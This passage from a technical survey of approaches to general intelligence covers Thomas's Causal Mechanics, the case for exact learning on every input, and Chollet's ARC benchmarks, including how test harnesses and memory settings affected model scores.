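Thomas uses the argument against the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. If large models converge on one representation because they all fit the same observations, that representation could be equally compatible with all three mechanisms. Convergence might also reflect a shared training method rather than the world, since networks with the same outputs can have very different internal structure. But Huh and colleagues describe the shared representation as a statistical model of reality, and Thomas's argument refutes the stronger claim that such a model is always enough to choose actions.

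The argument also doesn't show that prediction is the wrong aim, because a system that acts and then predicts the results of its actions will learn the right-hand column of the table by lowering its prediction error. The argument supports giving agents the kind of experience that Silver and Sutton want them to have. It also doesn't count against Bayesian reasoning, which produced the odds of 40 to 1 once the hypotheses covered interventions. Thomas replies, correctly, that somebody has to supply those hypotheses, but that is a different objection. Text contains many reports of experiments, so how much language models learn about causes is an empirical question.

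### New theories without new weights

A network by itself can compute only a fixed family of functions. But a model that can also write text, run code and keep notes can state a theory that isn't in its weights, work out its consequences and revise it, all without further training. For example, it could add a bacterium to its theory of what causes ulcers by writing a sentence.

Deutsch's view of computation supports this reply. He argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough speed and memory, because any universal computer can emulate any other. A language model that can run code on a computer with enough memory is also part of a universal system, so it can represent any theory a computer can. The human brain has a fixed basic design too, yet people invented quantum mechanics. Noticing that a theory is inadequate and finding a better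 one among an enormous number of alternatives is therefore harder than representing the better theory.

Models can use rules that first appear in a prompt. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested them on invented languages derived from English, with unfamiliar rules for things such as word order. Web searches and checks of eight text collections made it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. Because people wrote the rules, this is evidence about understanding a new theory, not inventing one.

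Other systems divide conjecture and criticism between roles described in text. *MECA* (2026), an agent that constructs mathematical conjectures, includes a "final challenger" that receives a conjecture without the reasoning that produced it. The challenger looks for a direct counterexample and is instructed not to treat a failed proof attempt as a refutation. This is close to Popper's method, although people wrote the standards of criticism.

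Choosing a good test has been a weak point for AI agents in science. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, a system whose agents try to refute hypotheses with data. Of the 128 failures analysed, 35.9% involved misreading a p-value, a standard statistical measure of how surprising a result is. In 28.1%, the agent failed to find an effective test, and in 17.2%, the test didn't logically bear on the hypothesis. Another model sorted the failures, and people agreed with 93.3% of the labels they checked. Those agents are now old, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a language model stated the rules of its task and reached the goal without testing rival explanations.

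An agent can therefore succeed at a task without having an explanation. *CausaLab* (2026) scores task success and explanation separately. An agent experiments on simulated crystals, then has to predict the frequency of a new one and write down which variables affect which others and by how much. The test compares this description with the true mechanism, which exposes agents that predict the frequency correctly but get the mechanism wrong.

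Thomas has another explanation for the apparent creativity of language models. In a conversation, the person chooses the questions, criticises the answers, and keeps the good ones, so the model's intelligence is partly "borrowed". This explanation fits many conversations, and it partly fits the Riemann proof, which had expert guidance. It fits less well with the core algorithm for 3-SAT, which Anthropic's model found with no human input. People posed that problem but didn't supply the conjecture that solved it.

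### Causal Mechanics

Thomas calls the constructive part of the programme Causal Mechanics. It has three main principles about how a system should organise its knowledge so that it can find and correct an error without damaging the rest.

Under the Locality–Autonomy Principle, changing one mechanism should affect only what lies downstream of it. In a model of a greenhouse, turning up the heater can change the temperature and plant growth, but it shouldn't change the rainfall outside. Developers can test this by making a small change to the heater and measuring the change in the model's rainfall, which should be zero.

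The principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms states that the way a cause arises is separate from the way it produces its effect. *Causal Inference* (2025) explains that, for two variables, the rule that takes $X$ to $Y$ should stay the same when the distribution of $X$ changes. If the principle holds, data from more than one setting can sometimes provide evidence about the direction of causation without an experiment. Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$ in the earlier example, and that in a second town $X$ is 1 in 80% of cases, while $Y$ still copies $X$ 90% of the time. Someone who believed that $Y$ causes $X$ would have to say that the chance of $X=1$ had risen from 0.90 to 0.97 when $Y$ is 1, and from 0.10 to 0.31 when $Y$ is 0. That account needs several changes between the towns, whereas the account in which $X$ causes $Y$ needs only a change in how often $X$ is 1. Thomas treats the principle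 as a conjecture and notes that it often fails, for example in feedback systems such as a thermostat.

The Compositional Autonomy Principle concerns analogies. If two domains share a structure, calculating in the first and then translating should give the same answer as translating first and then calculating. In Thomas's example, three items at \$15 each, with 20% off and \$5 for shipping, cost \$41. At 0.90 euros to the dollar, that is €36.90. Converting each price first gives the same total. If a system failed to convert the shipping fee, it would get €37.40, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

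The second part of the work appeared on October 28, 2025. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, represents causal mechanisms with energy functions, which are low when values fit together and high when they don't. Suppose that a heater at setting $x$ warms a room by $y$ degrees, with help from sunshine $u$, and that the energy is $(y-2x-u)^2$. The model answers a question about an intervention in three steps:

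1. It infers the background conditions. If the heater is at 1 and the room has warmed by 2.5 degrees, the energy is lowest when $u=0.5$.
2. It changes only the part under intervention, by setting the heater to 3.
3. It finds the new state of lowest energy with the same sunshine, which is 6.5 degrees.

No step requires a probability of sunshine. The method also specifies interventions in terms of mechanisms instead of individual units in a network, for which Thomas gives a good reason. Suppose a network adds two hidden units with values 1 and 2 to produce 3. Another network could store the sum, 3, in its first unit and 2 in its second, and output the first unit's value. The two networks always give the same answer, but setting the second unit to zero changes the first network's output to 1 and leaves the other's at 3.

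The proposal is much less radical than the philosophy behind it. Thomas describes these models as a layer that supplements neural networks, and suggests enforcing the principles with extra penalties during training. People would still choose the training objective and design the family of models. So far the programme consists of principles and diagnostics, with empirical demonstrations left for later.

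It also leaves out the step it presents as most important. Its diagnostics can show that a mechanism is wrong, but not how a system would come up with a better one. Deutsch acknowledges that scientific methodology doesn't prescribe how to conjecture. This is a reasonable position for a philosopher of science, who can leave conjecture to scientists, but anyone who wants to build an AGI this way will need a procedure for generating conjectures.

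## The case for exact learning: correct on every input

Thomas worries about systems that can't represent the correct theory. But a system that can represent the right rule can still learn the wrong one, even after training on plenty of data and reaching a tiny average error. György and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think this is the main weakness of statistical generalisation. They want researchers to aim instead for exact learning, which means learning a rule that gives the correct answer on every valid input.

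They focus on deduction, which derives new facts from known facts and rules. A few rules of tax law settle an enormous number of cases, including cases nobody has considered, but one wrong step can make the result wrong. Their paper lists many failures by language models, such as GPT-4's success rate of 0.6% on a set of travel-planning problems. These examples are now dated, and newer models had already fixed some of them by 2025, although people kept finding similar ones. The mathematical part of the argument doesn't depend on how any particular model performs.

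### Average error and worst-case error

The standard method lowers a model's average loss over inputs from the training source. Exact learning means lowering the loss on the worst input:

$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell((x,Y),\theta)\,\big|\,x\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $Y$ is a correct answer to it, and $\sup$ means the largest value over all valid inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a single input that the model always gets wrong makes $L^*$ equal to 1.

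This worst-case loss is also the model's average loss under the worst possible distribution shift. Suppose a model is wrong on one input in a thousand, so its average loss in training is 0.001. Some users will meet the bad input more often, and for a user who asks about nothing else, the average loss is 1. No distribution can be worse, because an average can't exceed its largest term. A model therefore does perfectly under every distribution only if it is correct on every input, which no fixed set of benchmarks can guarantee.

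### Two rules that random examples don't separate

One of György and colleagues' examples is a program that compares two whole numbers, each written with $m$ bits. With $m = 50$, the numbers can be as large as about $10^{15}$. One rule returns yes if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and another returns yes only if it is greater. Both rules are simple, since each compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. Each returns yes for about half of all pairs. They disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability $p = 2^{-50}$ if the bits are random.

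A learner that has seen no ties can't know which rule produced its data. The proof turns this into a number:

1. The probability that $n$ random examples include no tie is $(1-p)^n$, which is at least $1-np$.
2. If $n$ is no more than $1/(2p)$, this probability is at least one half.
3. Without a tie, both rules give exactly the same labelled examples, so the learner draws the same conclusion from them. That conclusion is wrong for at least one of the rules.
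4. The learner's probabilities of failing on the two rules therefore add up to at least one half, so one of them is at least one quarter.

For 50-bit numbers, $1/(2p)$ is $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion examples. Reaching a small average error takes far fewer. For rules of this type on $d$ input bits, the average error after $n$ examples is at most of order $d\log(n/\delta)/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 input bits, an average error of 1% takes roughly 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

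An error that turns up once in $10^{15}$ random tests can be much more common in practice, because real inputs aren't random strings of bits. Football scores are often level, and a shop that gives a discount on orders of "\$50 or more" will see many orders of exactly \$50. Random sampling can produce any pair of numbers, so the failure isn't due to gaps in the training distribution.

A program can escape the theorem by always returning "greater than or equal to", whatever the data, and it will be right whenever that is the rule. György and colleagues answer this with a second theorem, about learners without such a built-in bias. For ordinary feedforward networks trained in the usual way, the order of the input bits makes no difference, and flipping all the answers in the training data flips the predictions. Swapping the two numbers and flipping every answer turns "greater than or equal to"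 into "greater than". Such a network is therefore equally likely to fail on either rule, and it does so at least a quarter of the time unless it sees about $2^{49}$ examples. A similar result holds for transformers, which are sensitive to order but start out treating the symbols 0 and 1 alike, because exchanging those two symbols also reverses the comparison.

These theorems cover learning from labelled examples alone. A language model can also read a sentence saying that ties count, which trillions of random examples might not show. This greatly limits where the theorems apply, because people have already written down most of the rules they want machines to follow. But the model still has to apply the sentence correctly to every pair of numbers, and it learned how to do that from examples.

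### Learning from a teacher

The term "exact learning" comes from early work on learners that ask questions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies several kinds of question, two of which became especially important. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item fits the rule. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is correct. If the rule is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

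Angluin gives the example of a learner that has to work out when one poker hand beats another. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. In an equivalence query, it might propose that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could reject this rule by giving the same two hands as a counterexample, since the pair of twos fits the rule but loses.

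A learner that can ask questions can separate the two comparison rules with just one, by asking whether 5 compared with 5 gives a yes. More generally, with any finite set of candidate rules, the learner can propose a rule that gives each input the answer that most remaining candidates give. Every counterexample shows that the majority was wrong on that input, which eliminates at least half of the candidates. A million candidates take about 20 queries. In most domains, however, keeping track of all the candidates is infeasible. Some problems also stay hard even with a teacher. If the rule accepts only one secret 50-bit password, and each wrong guess rules out only itself, the learner may need $2^{50}-1$ queries.

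Angluin also considers replacing the teacher with random tests, so that the learner accepts a rule once enough random examples agree with it. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time would pass 1,000 such tests only about four times in 100,000, but one that is wrong only on ties would almost always pass. A teacher could find that rare counterexample. With random tests, the learner gets a rule that is probably approximately correct, which is statistical generalisation again.

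In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained restricted transformers that can be converted into readable Python code. One task was to label each value in a list with the number of times it appears. A model got every sampled test list right, but a search for counterexamples found that it output six when given seven copies of the number 4. The code counted to seven correctly but couldn't output seven, because no training example had required it.

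A second model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000. Lee and colleagues then added training examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all of which answered every possible input correctly. But a program that ranks values by frequency still made mistakes after similar changes. Testing every input is also possible only when there are few of them.

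### How gradient descent chooses a rule

When several rules fit the training data, the training method determines which one the model learns. For example, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy (the negative-log loss that language models also use) converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one furthest from the closest examples on either side.

Suppose a simplified learner sees only the difference between two whole numbers and should answer yes if it is zero or more. Any threshold between −1 and 0 is correct on every input. If the closest training examples on each side have differences of −2 and 3, training moves the threshold halfway between them, to 0.5, and the learner wrongly answers no whenever the two numbers are equal. This happens even if the threshold starts at −0.5, which is correct, because cross-entropy never reaches zero and training keeps increasing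 the learner's confidence on the training examples.

György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic task exactly, and further training on correct examples destroyed the solution. A loss that counted only mistakes would not have changed the weights. Gradient descent can't easily use such a loss, because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change the number of mistakes.

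Well-chosen examples solve the problem for the simplified learner. Two examples, with differences of −1 and 0, put the threshold at −0.5. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on $d$ bits, a maximum-margin learner can learn the rule exactly from some set of at most $2d+2$ examples. The boundary for the complete set of inputs depends only on the inputs closest to it, and $d+1$ pairs of these, with one member on each side, are enough to determine it. For two 50-bit numbers, a learner needs at most 202 chosen examples, compared with the 563 trillion it might need if they were drawn at random.

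However, such a teaching set works for only one rule and one type of learner. A neural network would probably do badly with the same 202 examples, because so many other rules would fit them. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to calculate. Even with a good teaching set, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin boundary very slowly in György and colleagues' simulations, though they suggest that larger steps might help. The teacher also has to know the rule already, which is possible for arithmetic or tax law but not for an undiscovered law of nature.

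### Teaching the steps

Another remedy is to teach the procedure instead of only showing its results. György and colleagues tested this on logic problems from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Each problem contains some facts, some rules such as "if frail then grumpy", and a question about whether a statement follows. One way to generate the problems, the rule-priority method, picks rules and facts at random and derives what follows. The other, the label-priority method, first labels each statement true or false and then picks rules consistent with those labels.

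Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on logic problems generated by a method called rule-priority. On problems that needed six steps of reasoning, it scored 95.5% when the test problems were generated the same way and 57.3% when they were generated by a different method. The network was capable of the task, because the researchers had also set its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. Training instead led it to statistical shortcuts, which are patterns that help predict the answer but don't determine it. For example, a statement is more likely to follow when a problem contains more rules, so counting the rules gives a better-than-chance guess.

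György and colleagues trained one version of a ten-layer transformer to answer rule-priority problems directly and another to write out a reasoning trace first, repeatedly applying a rule to the known facts and adding the result to those facts. The version with traces had an accuracy of 1.0 on rule-priority problems and 0.999 on label-priority problems, which it had never trained on. Learning a single step is easier than learning to perform a whole chain of steps inside the network. This was still not exact learning, and even a perfect score on their test of 2,048 random problems would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.15%.

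Direct answers can improve too. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. The correlation between the answer and the number of times the queried statement appeared then fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Training on both direct answers and traces raised the accuracy of direct answers on label-priority problems by about 19 percentage points on average, as long as the proofs were no longer than those in training. With enough layers, direct answers were nearly as accurate as traces, but models still needed traces for longer proofs. Reliance on shortcuts therefore depends partly on the data and the network's depth, and developers can reduce it without giving up statistical training.

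Researchers have also proved that neural networks can learn some procedures exactly. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) break binary addition into local steps, such as adding two bits and passing on a carry. They prove that a large enough group of two-layer networks can, with high probability, learn these steps and then add without error. For 10-bit numbers, this takes only 40 training examples. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to procedures such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Both proofs assume infinitely wide networks, and a person must still divide each procedure into steps.

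### A network that learned long addition

The most impressive experiment so far is in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026). E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can learn every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. Papazov and colleagues therefore train their learner on traces of an expert program. The traces include what the program reads, writes and does next, but not its internal state.

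Their learner works on a grid, much as a child does sums on squared paper. It keeps a list of numbers $h$ as its memory, for instance of whether it is carrying a 1. At each step it does the following:

1. It reads the symbol $x_t$ in its current cell.
2. It scores every symbol it could write and every direction it could move, and picks the highest score of each kind:

$$\text{write} = \arg\max\big(B[x_t]\,h_{t-1}\big), \qquad \text{move} = \arg\max\big(C[x_t]\,h_{t-1}\big)$$

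3. It updates its memory with $h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$.

The learner learns three matrices, $A$, $B$ and $C$, for each symbol. It never has to hold the whole sum in memory, because the grid can grow.

After training on 250 traces of decimal addition with numbers of at most three digits, the best models added 5,000-digit numbers. When both numbers were all nines, the addition took 50,070,010 steps, and the models got every step right. Another model, with 4,335 parameters, learned to run other programs written on the grid. It trained on 75 traces from five programs with inputs of at most five symbols, then ran those programs and five new ones correctly in every test on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

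The training data didn't force this result. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty controller that matches the expert on every binary sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs only 14 internal states, while the expert needs 11. Most of the larger models in one set of experiments avoided this fault, although they were large enough to implement it. Gradient descent therefore seems to favour the correct rule in this setting, but nobody has yet explained why. The result is good evidence that networks trained by gradient descent can learn exactly, although the experiment depended on complete traces from a program that already solved the task.

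### Checking that a rule is exact

One objection to exact learning is that developers can't tell when they have achieved it. There are $2^{100}$ pairs of 50-bit numbers, far too many to test. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that a tester has to try every input if the circuit under test might have just one gate more than a circuit that computes the right rule. The extra gate could recognise one particular input and change the answer there. Such a faulty circuit exists for each input, and a test on any one input exposes only the circuit that fails there. One extra attention head, with a few extra coordinates to carry its signal, causes the same difficulty in a transformer.

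In their experiments, some transformers made no errors in extensive checks on binary addition but then made some on a larger test set. Different models often failed on different inputs.

Papazov and colleagues prove that, for programs that can run on inputs of any length, no general method can work out how many lengths to test. They instead inspected their trained networks by running each one many times, grouping memory states that were close together, and treating each group as one state of a simple machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then wrote proofs that the resulting machines follow the correct procedure on inputs of every length, and the researchers checked the proofs. These proofs cover the network itself only if its memory never drifts away from those groups. The researchers support this assumption with tests but don't prove it.

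This works for a controller with a few dozen states, but a language model is far more complicated. György and colleagues reply that exactness can be a useful goal even where nobody can confirm it. They suggest searching for inputs on which a model fails, designing models that are easier to verify, and requiring answers in a fixed format to reduce ambiguity. They also suggest building known symmetries of the task into the network, which leaves fewer wrong rules it could learn.

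### Leaving deduction to a symbolic system

A critic could accept that deduction must be exact but deny that a network has to learn it exactly. A learned model can propose steps, and a conventional program can reject the bad ones. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, describe modern AI for proofs and programming as a statistical proposer combined with a deductive verifier. In such a system, a bad guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem.

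György and colleagues accept this for games and formal mathematics. Their objection concerns problems stated in ordinary language, which a model must first translate into formal language. If the translation is wrong, even a faultless proof answers the wrong question. They cite Goedel-Prover, a 2025 system that translated familiar kinds of problem correctly 76% of the time and other kinds 46% of the time. Those figures are old, but the difficulty is real. It didn't affect Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, because the Lean community checked it against a formal statement that experts had already vetted.

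Translation is also a weak point for exact learning, because any system that takes instructions in ordinary language has to decide what they mean. Even the person who wrote "the discount applies above \$50" may be unsure whether it covers an order of exactly \$50.

Critics can also say that the standard method is working, since each generation of models makes fewer mistakes. György and colleagues reply that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable if they could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want very low rates of serious error, but it doesn't establish that a model must be correct on every input. Engineers, for example, build aircraft to strict limits on the probability of failure, but don't require it to be zero.

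### Exactness and general intelligence

The title of *Beyond Statistical Learning* calls exact learning essential for general intelligence, but people don't seem to meet this standard. Barncard writes in *Even or odd* (2013) that almost all adults understand that only the last digit determines whether a number is even. Yet Gary Lupyan reports in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, and that many did not classify triangles with three unequal sides as triangles. They made such mistakes without time pressure, even when they could state the full rule.

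If these adults are generally intelligent, general intelligence can't require applying every known rule without error. But people can check their work, notice that 798 ends in an 8, and use pencil and paper or a calculator when accuracy matters. Similarly, a language model can write and run a short program to compare two numbers. General intelligence seems to need the ability to recognise when a task calls for exactness and to find a reliable way to achieve it.

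György and colleagues' argument is also about deduction, and they accept that some problems, such as recognising images or speech, are defined only through data. A doctor has no rule that correctly predicts every patient's response to a drug, because two patients with identical records may respond differently. Many practical tasks combine both kinds of problem. An insurer has to judge from photographs and reports whether a storm damaged a roof, and statistical learning suits that judgement. The policy's rules then determine the payment, which the customer can reasonably expect to be exactly right.

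## The case for building programs to meet new tasks

Exact learning suits tasks whose rules somebody already knows. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, is more interested in tasks that neither a system nor its developers have seen before. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. People have to learn chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably learn many other things, but a chess program may be unable to do anything else.

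Chollet therefore separates skill from the process that produces it. The chess program has the skill, but the intelligence belongs to whatever created it, in this case a group of engineers.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond its training. In simplified form:

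$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value}\times\text{skill}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

A task's value is how much the people measuring intelligence care about it. Chollet defines the three terms in the fraction relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it gains from practice, as a share of the same program. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing when the initial system is combined with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

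Suppose the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long, and the simplest rule that fits the training examples supplies 200 of them. Two systems reach the same skill after each gains 300 bits from practice. The first started with 100 other relevant bits, which leaves 700 that neither the rule nor its prior knowledge supplies, so it scores 0.7/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.75. The second started with 500, so it scores 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.38. Prior knowledge lowers the score because it both reduces the numerator and increases the denominator, and a system that starts with the whole solution scores zero.

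Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The formula also leaves out how much computation a system uses, so one that tried a billion ideas could score as well as one that tried ten. Chollet acknowledges that other kinds of efficiency matter and offers the definition as a guide for research, not as the only correct one.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) was Chollet's attempt to turn this into a test. It had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Every puzzle is unique, and the rules use only concepts close to those people seem to be born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

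### Searching for a short program

Chollet suggested treating ARC as program induction, which means searching for a short program that explains a few examples. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with grids one row high. A 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 |
| Second example | 5 5 0 | 0 5 5 |
| Test | 4 0 7 | ? |

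Suppose the solver writes programs in a language with 16 instructions, so each instruction takes 4 bits. It might consider these three programs:

| Program | Length | Fits the examples? | Answer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every cell right, wrapping round, then do it again | 8 bits | Only the first | None |
| Mirror the row | 4 bits | Both | 7 0 4 |
| Select the coloured cells, then push them to the right edge | 8 bits | Both | 0 4 7 |

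Two programs fit the examples but give different outputs for the test. If the solver weights programs by length, as Solomonoff induction does, the mirror gets $2^{8-4}$, or 16, times the weight of the other program. The mirror could still be wrong, since a third example that turned 6 0 2 into 0 6 2 would rule it out.

Chollet warns that the simplest program that fits the examples often won't generalise, and illustrates this with labelled points on a line. If −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true, the rule "greater than 0" fits both, but it gets a new point wrong: −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored the old points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

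The other difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 16 instructions, there are about 1.1 trillion programs ten instructions long. A learned model can make the search manageable by predicting the next instruction. If it gives the right one a probability of one half at every step, it will write the correct program about once in 1,024 attempts. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys methods that combine symbolic search with neural learning.

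In 2019 Chollet thought researchers would have to design a special programming language for ARC, with concepts such as objects built in. This is no longer necessary, because language models can write candidate programs. SOAR, which won one of ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, fine-tunes a language model on records of its own searches. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-designed language.

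A system can also adapt to new puzzles by changing a network's weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch at test time on the training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network learned a separate set of numbers to represent each puzzle and shared its other weights across all of them. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

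### Ndea and AlexNot

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to combine program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) with deep learning. In a statement carried by the jobs site Zero G Talent, the company compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning in about 2012 and calls the two equally important. It says most leading laboratories see program synthesis as only a small part of what AGI needs. Zero G Talent also lists a seed funding round in January 2026 and more than 15 staff. The statement describes Ndea's aims and gives no experimental results, so the case for program induction rests on other people's systems.

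AlexNot is a useful example of building programs to meet new tasks because it contains no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes its evolutionary search for programs that compress a puzzle's examples well. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search towards concepts such as movement and counting. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time and costing \$0.000035 per puzzle.

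Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24.03% (ARC Prize, 2025). The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added.

AlexNot shows that search without a neural network can solve some unfamiliar puzzles very cheaply, and people can read every program it finds. It doesn't show that general intelligence needs this kind of search. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger argue for combining symbolic and neural approaches rather than making AI purely symbolic again.

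### From fixed puzzles to unfamiliar games

Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), noted that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Specialised systems did better, and ARC Prize (2024) reported that its contest that year raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, but Chollet still called its ability to adapt to new tasks unlike anything seen in earlier GPT models.

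ARC Prize promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to keep running its contest until an efficient open-source system reached 85%. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the same format but removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Most of the new puzzles combined several rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no special training had solved each puzzle.

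The best entries in 2025 used what ARC Prize calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly checks it against the examples and revises it. Even so, the top contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The first two versions supplied all the evidence with each puzzle, but in the third the player has to choose actions that will reveal the rules.

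The scoring also changed to compare the number of actions a model takes with the human median, so a model that wins by trying everything gets little credit. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed to complete each level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 on July 9, 2026, although it had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. By September, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6, had scored 99.95%.

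Smaller systems that run offline also scored highly in their own contest. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results announced on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### What the test program remembers

GPT-5.6's low score was partly due to the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version tested, could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

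Imagine that a player works out on move 12 that yellow blocks open doors. If the model doesn't write this in its notes, it has to discover it again on move 13. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old material with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. (The official 7.8% is for a different set of games.)

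In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided the developer reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and compacting the history.

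| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the first row by how much the model reasoned. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no extended reasoning. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Keeping what it had already worked out therefore raised its score more than reasoning longer about each move. Runs with the adapter also cost less, at \$17,000 to \$23,000 each, compared with \$26,000 to \$50,000 with the standard harness.

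### Standard training or adaptation during the test

These results can be read as showing that the standard method met Chollet's challenge. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8%, 62.7% and then 70.3% without a provider adapter, so memory supplied by the harness can't explain most of that rise. The newer models were better at deciding what to write down. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, without anyone needing to build in the special language that Chollet thought necessary in 2019. An entry such as "retract10 to2" recorded a planned change to one mechanism.

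On the other reading, the models succeeded because they learned during the test, which pretraining alone doesn't provide. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra built software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding a path, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. This closely matches Chollet's picture of an intelligent system that produces skilled programs.

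The leading contest systems worked in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open language model that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. The agents used short runs of actions to test guesses about a game, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts in files. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

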